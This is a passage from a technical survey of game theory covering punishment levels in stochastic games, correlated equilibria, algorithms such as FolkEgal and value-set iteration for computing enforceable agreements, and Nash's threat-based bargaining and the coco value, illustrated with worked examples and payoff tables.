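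Halpern and colleagues also construct a version in which punishing is credible. They limit the length of the punishment, as Fudenberg and Maskin did, and have the players replace their keys regularly. For any published key, some program has the matching secret key built in, and a player who happened to switch to that program would gain. Replacing the keys regularly keeps this gain small.

The encryption assumption is unproven, and it would be false if every problem in NP had a polynomial-time algorithm. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. They refute neither the assumption nor the theorem of Halpern and colleagues, which needs only some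 secure scheme to exist.

In practice, however, the punishers would have to choose a scheme that player 1 cannot break. If player 1 broke it, player 1 would know all their later moves in advance and get 1 at each step of the matching game, so the punishers would have done better flipping separate coins.

### Punishment levels in stochastic games

In a discounted stochastic game, Shapley's method also works for the independent punishment level. In each state, we replace the value of the matrix with the lowest payoff to which independent opponents can hold the player. Adding d to every entry still raises this number by d, so the contraction argument still holds and gives one level per state. But each iteration now requires solving a problem that is NP-hard in general.

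For players who don't discount, Neyman (2003), in *Stochastic Games: Existence of the Minmax*, proved that the independent level exists in every finite stochastic game. It is the limit of the discounted levels as δ approaches 1. For every ε > 0,

- the opponents have independent strategies that keep the player's average payoff within ε of the level or below it in every sufficiently long game, whatever the player does, and
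- the player has a reply to any independent strategies of the opponents that averages no more than ε below the level in every sufficiently long game.

The player may need a different reply to each combination of opponents' strategies. As in the matching game, the player's equilibrium payoff is therefore at least the punishment level, but the player cannot guarantee that level. Neyman proves separately that the security level exists.

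The punishers use the method of Mertens and Neyman, in which a player adjusts a discount rate according to a running total. They must all use the same rate at the same time. They can do this without communicating, because the rate depends only on past states and moves, which everyone sees.

### Agreements with private signals

If players receive private correlated signals, the security level becomes the floor again. *Characterization of correlated equilibria in stochastic games* (Solan, 2001) adds a device that sends each player a private signal at every step. The signals depend only on the device's earlier signals, not on the play.

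Solan calls a payoff combination rational if the players can reach it, or get arbitrarily close to it, by a joint plan from which nobody gains more than a negligible amount by deviating. A player may choose the best moment to deviate, but from the next step on the others punish forever, acting as a single opponent. This is the deviation condition from the fisheries, with the coordinated punishment level of the state the deviation leads to. Solan proves that the rational payoffs are exactly the equilibrium payoffs of the game with the device. Unlike Dutta's theorem, this result doesn't assume that levels are the same in every state.

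Since the device can't detect who has deviated, its signals recommend an action to each player for every possible history, including those with a deviation. They also reveal all the recommendations from the previous step, so that the players can check who deviated. If each player's punishment level is the same after every history, one round of signals before the game starts is enough. With at least four players and finitely many actions, private messages between the players can replace the device.

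The theorem leaves open whether every game has rational payoffs. Solan and Vieille (2002) showed in *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that, with such a device, every finite stochastic game with long-run average payoffs has an equilibrium payoff, and therefore has rational payoffs.

### Everyone above the floor

*Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2018) studies a requirement that is weaker than equilibrium and uses no device. A single combination of strategies must give every sufficiently patient player at least the independent punishment level, minus a small ε, from every starting state. Such a combination always exists, and each player needs at most as many memory states as the number of game states times the number of players, which is 30 for three players and ten game states.

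Stationary equilibria for a given δ don't solve this problem. In Sorin's game, where the floors are 1/2 for the row player and 2/3 for the column player, the row player's equilibrium probability of stopping falls to 0 as δ approaches 1. In the limit, play never stops, and the column player averages only 1/2.

An acceptable combination in that game has the row player stop with probability 1/100 at each step while the column player tosses a fair coin. The row player gets 1/2, and a patient column player gets nearly 1. This isn't an equilibrium, because one of the column player's actions gives her 2 forever if the row player stops while she is playing it. She could get nearly 2 by playing that action every time. Acceptability requires only that players receive their floor, while an equilibrium also requires that no player can gain by deviating while the others are still cooperating.

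In *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions*, Flesch and Solan (2022) extended acceptability to every subgame. They showed that for any ε > 0, some combination of strategies gives each player at least the independent punishment level minus ε after every history. The result holds for games with finitely many players and actions, countably many states, and any bounded, Borel-measurable payoff that depends on the whole course of play.

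Their proof reduces the infinite game to one-shot games, using a technique that goes back to Donald Martin. They assign each player a number after every history, at most ε below the player's punishment level there. In the one-shot game where the payoffs are the expected numbers at the next step, the punishment level is at least the current number. They choose these numbers so that players who get at least their one-shot punishment level after every history also get at least that much in the whole game. It is therefore enough to play a Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, since an equilibrium gives each player at least their punishment level.

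Those one-shot equilibria use numbers based on the floors, though, and actual future payoffs may be much higher, so a player may still gain by deviating. In the fishery with the fence, restraint in both High and Low is acceptable after every history if the fishers are patient, because it yields 3 in the long run, above the floor of 1. Yet either fisher gains by grabbing in High, however patient both are.

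Simon asked in 2016 whether a three-player stochastic game could have payoffs that always add up to zero and yet give every player a positive punishment level. Flesch and Solan's theorem rules this out, because some combination of strategies would then give all three players positive payoffs, which cannot add up to zero.

### Whether equilibria always exist

With discounting, every finite stochastic game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. For very patient players, it is not known whether every finite game has a single combination of strategies that is an approximate equilibrium whenever the game is long enough, with payoffs that converge. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, still lists this as an open problem. Such a combination exists for two players, for three players when play can leave only one state, and for any number of players with perfect information.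 Flesch and Solan proved that an approximate equilibrium exists after at least one history, though not necessarily from the start. Some games have no combination of strategies that is an approximate equilibrium after every history.

In *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, Solan and Vieille (2025) added another class of games with any number of players. These games have one live state, where players receive nothing until play ends, and then everyone receives a positive payoff. Solan and Vieille link two combinations of actions that keep play going if they differ in one player's action, which divides these combinations into connected groups. They require that no group consist of all the combinations that can be formed from a fixed set of actions for each player. Every group then contains a combination from which several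 players can end play by changing their actions together, although none of them could do so alone. The equilibria they construct rely on minimax punishment of anyone who deviates.

In stopping games, each player decides when to stop, and the first stop ends play. Proving that approximate equilibria exist in these games is harder with more players. Existence was already known for two players, and *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves it for three. For four or more, the proof requires that the information arriving at each step can serve as a source of fresh randomness. Whether equilibria exist without this condition is unknown.

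## Computing a fair agreement above the security levels, 2005 to 2009

In a two-player one-shot game, a linear program can find each player's security level and the strategy the other player can use to hold a deviator to it. Littman and Stone (2005) used this in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* to turn the folk theorem into an algorithm for two-player repeated games. In polynomial time, the algorithm computes the security levels, picks an agreement above them and constructs strategies that enforce it.

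This makes a repeated game easier to solve than a single round of it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot two-player game was a well-known open problem in 2005. Computer scientists have since shown that it is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it. In a one-shot equilibrium, each player's mix has to be a best response to the other's, so the two mixes depend on each other. In the repeated game, each threat comes from its own zero-sum game, so the players can work out the threats one at a time.

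### Choosing and enforcing an agreement

In Harsanyi's game, the floors are 1.5 and 1.6, and every feasible pair of payoffs above them is an equilibrium payoff for patient players, so such an algorithm has to choose one pair. In their later work on stochastic games, Munoz de Cote and Littman choose the egalitarian point, which maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their floors.

In Harsanyi's game this point lies on the edge between (3, 1) and (1, 4). If the row player gains t over his floor on this edge, the column player gains 1.65 − 1.5t over hers. The gains are equal at t = 0.66, which gives the row player 2.16 and the column player 2.26. To get these payoffs, the column player always plays Left, and the row player plays Top in 29 of every 50 steps and Bottom in the other 21.

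The Nash bargaining solution is also a defensible choice. It maximises the product of the gains, which here gives gains of 0.55 and 0.825, and it has the advantage of not depending on the units. If we double all the row player's payoffs, the egalitarian point moves and he gets the equivalent of 1.97 in the original units instead of 2.16, while the Nash solution does not change.

The agreement also needs a punishment. Suppose the players care only about their long-run average, and the row player plays Top on a step where the schedule calls for Bottom. He gains 2. If the column player then punishes him for four steps before returning to the schedule, the deviation adds four steps and at most 2 + 4 × 1.5 = 8 to his total, or at most 2 per added step. This is less than the 2.16 he averages by complying. Three steps would be too few, because he could then get 6.5/3, or about 2.17, per added step.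 Two steps are enough to deter the column player.

A player following these strategies needs to remember only the position in the schedule and how much punishment remains. Littman and Stone show how to find such finite-state strategies efficiently and write them down compactly.

### FolkEgal

Littman and Stone's method takes a payoff table as input. For a stochastic game, the table would need a row or column for every plan. A player with five actions in each of 20 states has 5²⁰ plans, or about 95 trillion, even counting only non-random stationary ones. In 2008, Munoz de Cote and Littman introduced FolkEgal, an algorithm that works directly on the states instead of a table.

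The players play the same stochastic game repeatedly. Each round begins in the same state, and after each step the round continues with probability δ. A player's payoff for a round is the sum of the payoffs in it, and each player wants to maximise their average payoff per round over infinitely many rounds. So δ acts as a discount factor within each round, but there is no discounting between rounds.

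FolkEgal proceeds as follows:

1. Solve each player's auxiliary zero-sum game, for example by value iteration, to get the floors, the guaranteeing strategies and the punishments.
2. Take the pair of floors as the disagreement point, and measure all payoffs as gains over it.
3. Find the joint plan that is best for player 1, ignoring player 2's payoff, and call its pair of payoffs R. Find the joint plan that is best for player 2 and call its pair L.
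4. If player 1's gain at R is no larger than player 2's, R is already the egalitarian point, because no plan gives player 1 more. The same goes for L with the players swapped.
5. Otherwise, search the edge of the feasible region between L and R for the pair with equal gains.
6. Alternate between the two plans on either side of that pair in the right proportion, and threaten anyone who deviates with the punishment from step 1.

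Steps 3 and 5 are tractable because they treat the two players as a single decision-maker who controls both actions. For a weight w between 0 and 1, this decision-maker replaces each pair of payoffs with w times player 1's payoff plus (1 − w) times player 2's. The result is a Markov decision process, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Its solution is a plan whose payoffs lie on the outer edge of the feasible region. These steps can ignore incentives because the threats deter the players from deviating from the plan.

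The search uses the weight at which L and R have the same weighted sum. In Harsanyi's game, L is (1, 4) and R is (3, 1), so the weight is 0.6 and both sums are 2.2. No other cell has a higher sum, so the line between L and R is the edge of the region, and the search can stop and return the point (2.16, 2.26) on that line. In a larger game, another plan may have a higher weighted sum. If so, its payoffs replace L if player 2 gains more from it than player 1 does, and R otherwise, and the search continues with a new weight.

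One branch of the published algorithm, FolkEgal, can return strategies that are not an equilibrium. If no agreement gives both players more than a small ε above their floors, the algorithm treats the game like a zero-sum game and has both players use their guaranteeing strategies. Suppose the row player has the payoffs 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row, as before, but the column player gets 0 in every cell. No agreement can give her a gain, and every strategy guarantees her 0, so the algorithm may have her always play Left. The row player's maximin strategy then gives him 1.5, although he could get 3 by playing Top. Keeping the plan for the egalitarian point, with its threats, would fix the problem, because a player who cares about the long-run average loses nothing by honouring an agreement that gives exactly the floor.

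### Why a few searches are enough

The feasible region can have a huge number of corners, so FolkEgal needs a bound on how many plans it tries. L is the highest point of the region and R is the rightmost. Every feasible point above the line LR therefore lies in the right triangle formed by LR, the horizontal line through L and the vertical line through R.

Each search finds a plan P and shows that nothing feasible lies beyond the line through P parallel to LR. The unexplored region on the relevant side of P is a smaller triangle whose longest side joins P to either L or R. Munoz de Cote and Littman prove that this triangle has at most half the area of the previous one.

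If the search stops when the triangle has area ν, the algorithm settles for the best point on the longest side. The triangle's height h above that side can't exceed the side's length, so ν is at least h²/2, and h is at most √(2ν). Moving a distance h changes each player's gain by at most h, so stopping costs at most √(2ν). Starting from area ν₀, an error of at most ε therefore takes no more than about

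log₂(2ν₀/ε²)

searches. If L and R differ by 100 in each player's payoff, ν₀ is 5,000, and 27 searches are enough for an error of 0.01.

The number of searches needed is even lower. If the new line cuts the old triangle at a fraction t of its height, the remaining triangle has at most t(1 − t) of the old area, which is never more than a quarter. In the example, 14 searches are enough.

### Five grid games

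Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five small grids. Two players start in different cells, and at each step they simultaneously move to a neighbouring cell or stand still. If they try to enter the same cell, a coin decides who gets it. The round ends when either player reaches a goal, which is worth 100, and both score if they arrive together. Each move subtracts 1 from a player's score, or 10 in the asymmetric game, and standing still subtracts nothing. δ is 0.95.

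They compared four methods. Under safe play, both players use maximin strategies. Under optimistic play, each assumes that the other is trying to help. The third method uses value iteration to pick a correlated equilibrium in each state, meaning a joint lottery that recommends an action to each player and gives neither a reason to disobey. These are the payoffs per round:

| Game | Safe play | Optimistic play | Correlated equilibrium | FolkEgal |
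|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.0, 0.0 | 45.7, 45.7 | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7, 43.7 | 42.7, 42.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 46.0, 46.0 | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0.0, 0.0 | −20.0, −20.0 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0.0, 0.0 | −200.0, −200.0 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

The safe-play column shows what two cautious players get when they play each other. This can be more than either could guarantee against a hostile opponent, as in the symmetric game of Hargreaves Heap and Seven, so the security levels are at most the numbers in that column. In three of the games the security levels are exactly 0, because a player can always get 0 by standing still.

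In the prisoner's dilemma grid, each player can race for a shared goal in the centre, with an even chance of getting there first, or walk a little further to a private goal at the side. Racing is better whatever the other player does, so safe play and correlated equilibrium both lead to a race. FolkEgal found a solution slightly better than sending both players to the sides, which is what Munoz de Cote and Littman had expected. One player walks to the central goal but waits next to it until the other is about to reach the private goal, which saves a step. They swap roles every round. Each player's floor is at most 46.5, so each gains at least 42.3 over it.

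In chicken, both players want the short path through the centre. Under the correlated equilibrium, the same player takes it every time and gets 88.3, while the other gets 43.7, no more than under safe play. Under FolkEgal, one player goes through the centre and waits at the goal for the other. The player favoured by the correlated equilibrium gets 4.7 less, but the total rises from 132.0 to 167.2.

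Optimistic players do badly in the compromise game, where neither can reach a goal unless the other steps aside. Each assumes the other will, and they push against each other until the round ends. Each loses 1 per step, and a round is expected to last 20 steps, so the expected loss is 20 each.

The asymmetric game shows how much the agreement relies on threats. In about nine rounds out of ten, player B lets player A keep up, and they get 42.13 and 32.13. In the remaining rounds, B loses 10 by moving out of the way so that A can reach a nearby goal and get 85. This puts B below its floor of 0 in those rounds, and B could avoid the loss by standing still. B complies because A would punish a refusal in later rounds.

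The correlated-equilibrium method did better than Munoz de Cote and Littman expected. It found a Nash equilibrium in all five games, although it isn't guaranteed to, and in some other games it never converges. But it reached the egalitarian point only in the coordination game. In 2019, *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* made the egalitarian point a target for learning during play in repeated one-shot games.

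### What the restarts assume away

FolkEgal's guarantee depends heavily on restarting the game each round. Every round starts in the same state, so a deviation can't change anyone's floor in the next one. Consider the fishery where a lone grabber fences off the best waters and gets 3.5 per step from then on. Without restarts, both fishers grab at once, however patient they are. Now suppose each new round removes the fence and returns the stock to High. On the averaged scale, a lone grabber gets 4 − δ/2 instead of 3 in that round, but the other fisher can hold him to 1 in every later round, so restraint is an equilibrium for every δ.

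So FolkEgal suits situations that start afresh each time, such as a weekly auction or a new match between the same opponents, but not a one-off conflict that leaves the winner permanently stronger.

The equilibrium is also only a Nash equilibrium, so the players might not carry out the threats. In the coordination grid, a punisher gives up 82.8 per round to block the other player's way to the goal. This weakness is easier to repair. Because the players don't discount between rounds, a punishment of limited length doesn't lower the punisher's long-run average payoff, and they can use the credible punishments found for such players by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein. Players who do discount can use Fudenberg and Maskin's limited mutual punishment.

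The method also works only for two players. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) attributes this limit to a result by Borgs and colleagues, who proved that computing the punishment level is NP-hard with three or more players. The encrypted coin of Halpern and colleagues avoids this problem in repeated one-shot games if the players have limited computing power.

Memory, on the other hand, is a real advantage. Players who use stationary strategies can't react to a deviation that leaves the state unchanged, and this makes equilibria harder to compute as well as less rewarding. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) gives a simplified proof that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in two-player stochastic games where the players never move simultaneously. (Whether the floors are the right disagreement point for bargaining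 is a separate question, which depends on what each player's threat costs the other.)

### A set of payoffs for every state

A year before FolkEgal, Murray and Gordon's *Multi-Robot Negotiation* proposed a method that needs no restarts. The players talk first, then play a single endless stochastic game with ordinary discounting. Dutta's folk theorem covers such games only when the players are extremely patient, which Murray and Gordon considered unrealistic in most practical problems.

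Shapley's equation assigns one number to each state. Murray and Gordon instead assign a set W(z) to each state z, containing all combinations of payoffs that the players can sustain from there. They allow for threats through the deviation condition for stochastic games. If the plan calls for the joint action a in state z, write dᵢ(z, a) for what player i gets, on the averaged scale, from the most tempting deviation followed by punishment from the next state onwards. The sets then have to satisfy the following equation in every state:

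```
W(z) = all mixtures of the combinations
           (1 − δ) u(z, a) + δ Σ P(z′ | z, a) w(z′)
       over all joint actions a and all choices of w(z′) in W(z′)
       that give each player i at least dᵢ(z, a)
```

The mixtures come from a public lottery that the players hold when they reach the state. The algorithm starts with sets that are certainly too large and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, which gradually removes combinations.

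Starting with large sets matters because the equation can have several solutions. In the fishery without the fence, the sets that contain only (1, 1) in both states solve it for every δ. If each player will get 1 tomorrow whatever happens today, neither has a reason to show restraint, so both grab and get 1 again. But restraint is also sustainable when δ is at least 1/3. An algorithm that started with (1, 1) alone would never find this, because players show restraint today only if it is rewarded with restraint tomorrow. Shapley's equation has only one solution, so this problem doesn't arise there.

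Suppose instead that δ is 0.9 and the algorithm starts by allowing each fisher up to 4, the highest payoff in any step. After n updates, it estimates that mutual restraint is worth 3 + 0.9ⁿ to each fisher. A lone grab followed by punishment is worth only 1.3, so restraint survives every update, and its estimated value approaches 3. With the fence, a lone grab is worth 3.55. Restraint then survives five updates because the starting values are too high, but the sixth lowers its estimated value to 3.53 and rules it out. The method therefore detects the shift in the grabber's floor that restarts would hide.

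In Murray and Gordon's method, the players punish a deviator with an equilibrium they already know that is bad for that player, and they need one for each player. Because these punishments are subgame-perfect equilibria, the players would carry them out. But such an equilibrium may leave the deviator with more than the security level, and the method then misses some agreements that a harsher threat would sustain.

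A computer can't store arbitrary sets, so the algorithm keeps only the point of each set that lies farthest in each of a fixed number of directions. In one test, two players drove a robot together. Each controlled the speed of one wheel and had a different list of places to visit. The problem had about 25,000 states, and δ was 0.99. A player could punish the other by stopping their own wheel forever, which kept the robot from going anywhere. With two directions per state, the best the players could do was toss a coin between two selfish routes, but with four or more they found a cooperative route. Planning with 32 directions took a few hours on a desktop computer.

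The players then bargain over the equilibria they have found. They take turns making proposals, and after each one there is a small chance that talks break down. Under Murray and Gordon's assumptions, the outcome is close to the Nash bargaining solution. But it depends on what each player reveals. When Murray and Gordon limited one player's computing power, the other could shift the outcome by revealing only some of the equilibria she knew.

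### Bounding the error

Keeping a few points per set makes the sets too small, and losing one payoff can also rule out other agreements that relied on it as a future reward. Mac Dermed and Isbell pointed out in *Solving Stochastic Games* (2009) that Murray and Gordon's approximation can have unbounded error and is not guaranteed to finish in finite time.

The algorithm approximates each set from outside by moving a fixed collection of flat boundaries inward until each one touches the set, so the approximation always contains every payoff in the set. It stops when no set changes by more than ε in an update. The players can then follow a plan from which nobody gains more than ε/(1 − δ) by deviating, and no exact equilibrium is better for everyone than this plan. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.9, the gain is at most 0.2, measured in plain discounted sums.

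This method uses security levels as threats. Before the main calculation, Mac Dermed and Isbell solve an auxiliary game for each player, in which the other players coordinate to punish that player. The resulting threats are as harsh as possible but need not be credible.

Their example, the Breakup Game, shows why one number per state isn't enough. Two players take turns to pass or exit. If player 1 exits, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −2. If player 2 exits, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets −1. Passing gives both players 0. With δ = 0.9 and player 1 to move, the sustainable payoffs, again as plain sums, form a triangle with corners (1, −2), (1.8, −0.9) and (1, −0.5). Player 1 can guarantee 1 by exiting at once, and player 2's best deal gives player 1 exactly that floor. In this deal, player 1 keeps passing and player 2 exits with probability about 0.19 at each turn, which makes waiting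 worth the same to player 1 as exiting. (Mac Dermed and Isbell give 0.55, but exiting that often at every turn would be worth 1.56 to player 1.) If player 2 passes when the lottery selects an exit, player 1 exits immediately. A method that picks the single best action in each state can't find this equilibrium.

The running time grows linearly with the number of states, but the linear programs are manageable only up to about 15 joint actions. This rules out games with more than four players, as well as three-player games in which each player has three actions, since those have 27 joint actions.

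### What has replaced these methods

In 2011, MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues made the 2009 method about 240 times faster on random games with ten states, two players and two actions each (*Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*). They use the same boundary directions for every set and store only how far out each boundary lies. Each update then requires solving a series of ordinary linear programs, and the previous solution is usually a good starting point for the next. They also explain how to restrict the method to credible threats.

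Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, found that both the 2009 and the 2011 work lacked a formal analysis of their key claims. They gave a formal analysis of their own algorithm, which finds a correlated equilibrium that is nearly optimal for a coordinator. The coordinator recommends an action to each player at every step and can have any objective.

Their equation needs no separate punishments. The payoffs that follow a deviation must also belong to the set of sustainable payoffs for the next state, so every threat is credible, and the harshest threat against a player is the lowest payoff that the set gives that player. Repeated updates don't always shrink the gap between two guesses, so Shapley's contraction argument fails. Gan and Majumdar instead use a weaker property, that enlarging the sets before an update never shrinks the resulting sets. A theorem of Alfred Tarski then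 guarantees a largest solution, and they prove that updates starting from large enough sets converge to it.

The algorithm allows each player a small incentive τ to deviate, while the coordinator's payoff falls at most ε short of the best exact equilibrium. For n players, its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in

1/(ετ(1 − δ))ⁿ⁺¹.

The tolerance τ is unavoidable because, without it, even getting within a constant factor of the best value is NP-hard, and in some games a plan with only rational probabilities falls far short of the best one. Letting plans depend on the past also helps here, because the best stationary plan is NP-hard to approximate even with two players, four actions each and three steps.

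For a fixed number of players, this bound is polynomial but large. With two players, payoffs on a scale of length 1, δ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.02, it allows about a billion updates per state. FolkEgal needs to solve a few dozen planning problems and two zero-sum games, but only because the restarts mean it doesn't have to track what each state would allow.

Economists have developed similar algorithms for repeated games. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) computes the whole set of equilibrium payoffs when the players see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (November 2026) applies value-set iteration to a single planner who has to keep costs within limits. There, too, the best plan depends on the past, and the algorithm computes each decision only when the planner reaches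 it, because a complete plan could be too long to write down.

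## How threats move a bargain above the floor, 1953 to 2021

FolkEgal uses the security levels both as the least each player need accept and as the baseline for measuring their gains, but the minimum and the baseline can differ. What the players get if talks fail depends on what each would then do. A player who would get more than the other if talks failed can ask for a larger share, even if both have the same floor.

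### Bargaining from a fixed starting point

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who can gain by cooperating and who otherwise stay where they are. Neither can help or hurt the other without the other's consent, so neither has a threat to make. Nash measured each person's payoff as a gain over the outcome without cooperation and imposed four conditions on the solution:

- No other feasible agreement is better for both.
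- If the two are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- If some of the agreements they didn't choose become unavailable, their choice stays the same.
- Changing the units of a player's payoffs doesn't change the agreement.

Only the agreement with the largest product of gains meets all four. To see why, we can choose units in which that agreement gives each player a gain of 1. No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would raise the product. We can enclose the feasible pairs in a larger, symmetric region where this limit still holds. The gains chosen from that region must be equal and efficient, so the choice must be (1, 1). Removing the extra pairs doesn't change the choice, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

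In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. The trade that maximises the product of their gains gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If these numbers are dollars and the two can also pay each other, Bill gives up only the book for the same three objects. That trade is worth 18 to Bill and nothing to Jack, so Bill pays Jack 9 and each gains 9. When players can transfer payoffs like this, maximising the product of gains means making the total gain as large as possible and splitting it equally.

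### Choosing the threats first

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended this treatment to players who can hurt each other. Each player first commits to a threat, a strategy (possibly mixed) that the player will use if talks fail. The two then bargain from the payoffs these threats would produce. Nash had already derived such a solution in a 1950 version of the paper, written for the RAND Corporation, both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

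With transferable payoffs, the solution is a short formula. Let s be the largest total payoff the players can reach, and let π₁ and π₂ be their payoffs if talks fail. They split the gain equally, so player 1 gets

π₁ + (s − π₁ − π₂)/2 = (s + π₁ − π₂)/2,

and player 2 gets (s − π₁ + π₂)/2. Only the difference π₁ − π₂ matters. Player 1 wants it to be as large as possible and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. Its table contains player 1's payoff minus player 2's in each cell. If d is the value of that game, the players receive

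(s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2.

Kohlberg and Neyman use this game to show how the result can depart from the floors:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The feasible payoffs are symmetric, and both security levels are 0. Player 1 guarantees 0 by mixing evenly, and player 2 guarantees 0 by playing Left with probability 2/3. The largest total payoff is 3, so equal gains over the floors would give each player 1.5.

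But in the table of differences, every entry is 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row. Player 1 alone decides who comes out ahead, so d = 1 and the solution is (2, 1). If player 1 commits to Top and player 2 threatens Left, bargaining starts at (2, 1), with nothing left to gain. If player 2 threatens Right instead, bargaining starts at (−1, −2). The players then gain 3 each, which again leads to (2, 1).

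### Why the bargain respects the floor

Top is a risky thing to commit to, since it guarantees player 1 only −1. Even so, Nash's solution never gives a player less than the security level. Let v₁ be player 1's security level, and let player 1 threaten to use a maximin strategy. Whatever player 2 does, the expected payoffs u₁ and u₂ satisfy u₁ ≥ v₁ and u₁ + u₂ ≤ s. Hence

s + (u₁ − u₂) ≥ (u₁ + u₂) + (u₁ − u₂) = 2u₁ ≥ 2v₁.

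Player 1 can therefore guarantee a difference of at least 2v₁ − s. Since d is the largest difference that player 1 can guarantee, s + d ≥ 2v₁, and player 1's share is at least v₁. The same argument with the players swapped shows that player 2's share is at least v₂.

The starting point of the talks has no such protection. If the players in Harsanyi's game, where the floors are 1.5 and 1.6, can make side payments, the most they can share is 5, from Bottom and Left. The first player's payoff minus the second's is 2 or −2 in the top row and −3 or 2 in the bottom row. The zero-sum game with these payoffs has value d = −2/9, so the players' shares are (5 + d)/2 ≈ 2.39 and (5 − d)/2 ≈ 2.61. Equal gains over the floors would give 2.45 and 2.55.

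The row player's best threat is to play Top with probability 5/9, which is between 1/4, the probability that protects him best, and 4/5, the probability that hurts the column player most. If talks failed and both players carried out their threats, he would get about 1.43, less than his floor, and she would get about 1.65.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same formula by splitting every game into a competitive part and a cooperative part:

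(u₁, u₂) = ((u₁ − u₂)/2, (u₂ − u₁)/2) + ((u₁ + u₂)/2, (u₁ + u₂)/2).

The competitive part is a zero-sum game, and in the cooperative part both players have the same payoff. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the minimax value of the competitive part plus the highest payoff in the cooperative part. A linear program finds the first and a search through the cells finds the second, so the calculation takes polynomial time.

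Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally:

| | Airport | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they earn $300 and $100. If vendor 2 goes to the airport instead, the total rises from $400 to $680. Here d = $200, so the coco value is $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160. If they couldn't pay each other, they would toss a coin for the beach under Nash's 1950 solution. They would then average $420 and $140, a total $120 lower than with payments.

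John Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten had proposed solutions for games with threats separately, and Kalai and Kalai point out that these coincide when payoffs are transferable. Kalai and Kalai also show that the coco value is the only solution that meets five conditions:

- The shares add up to the largest possible total.
- A player who gets more than the other in every cell also gets the larger share.
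- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds it to that player's share.
- A new strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- Giving a player another strategy never lowers that player's share.

Equilibrium payoffs can violate the last condition, because giving a player an extra option can change how the opponent plays and leave that player worse off. An arbitrator has good reason to want the condition, since players would otherwise hide some of their options.

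### What a threat costs the threatener

Security levels leave out what it costs a player to carry out a threat. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, illustrate this with a game where player 1 can wipe out everyone's payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee 1 by playing Up and can hold player 2 to 0 by playing Down, so the floors are 1 and 0. The largest total payoff is 6, and splitting it so that both players gain equally over their floors gives 3.5 and 2.5. In the game of differences, player 1 does best with Down, so d = 0 and Nash's solution is (3, 3). The split based on the floors gives player 1 more because it combines two strategies that player 1 can't use together, since playing Down gives up the 1 that Up guarantees.

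Now suppose that Down lowers player 1's payoff by a further 1 when player 2 plays Left. The floors stay at 1 and 0, so a split based on them is still (3.5, 2.5). But d falls to −1, and Nash's solution moves to (2.5, 3.5).

Two firms that agree to fix prices show the same effect. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, and the firms' unit costs are 0.2 and 0.4. Each firm's floor is 0, because the other can flood the market. Their joint profit is largest, at 0.16, when the lower-cost firm produces everything. Splitting the gains over the floors equally would give each firm 0.08, even though the higher-cost firm would lose more money by flooding the market.

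For quantities q₁ and q₂, the difference between their profits is

(0.8 − q₁)q₁ − (0.6 − q₂)q₂.

No term in this expression contains both quantities, so each firm's best threat is to produce what it would as a monopolist. The monopoly profits are 0.16 and 0.09, so d = 0.07 and the firms get 0.115 and 0.045.

| Game, with side payments | Floors | Equal gains over the floors | Nash's solution with threats |
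|---|---|---|---|
| Top decides who is ahead | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1 |
| Harsanyi's game | 1.5, 1.6 | 2.45, 2.55 | 2.39, 2.61 |
| Hot-dog vendors | 300, 100 | 440, 240 | 440, 240 |
| Down costs nothing extra | 1, 0 | 3.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |
| Down costs 1 extra | 1, 0 | 3.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| Two firms | 0, 0 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.115, 0.045 |

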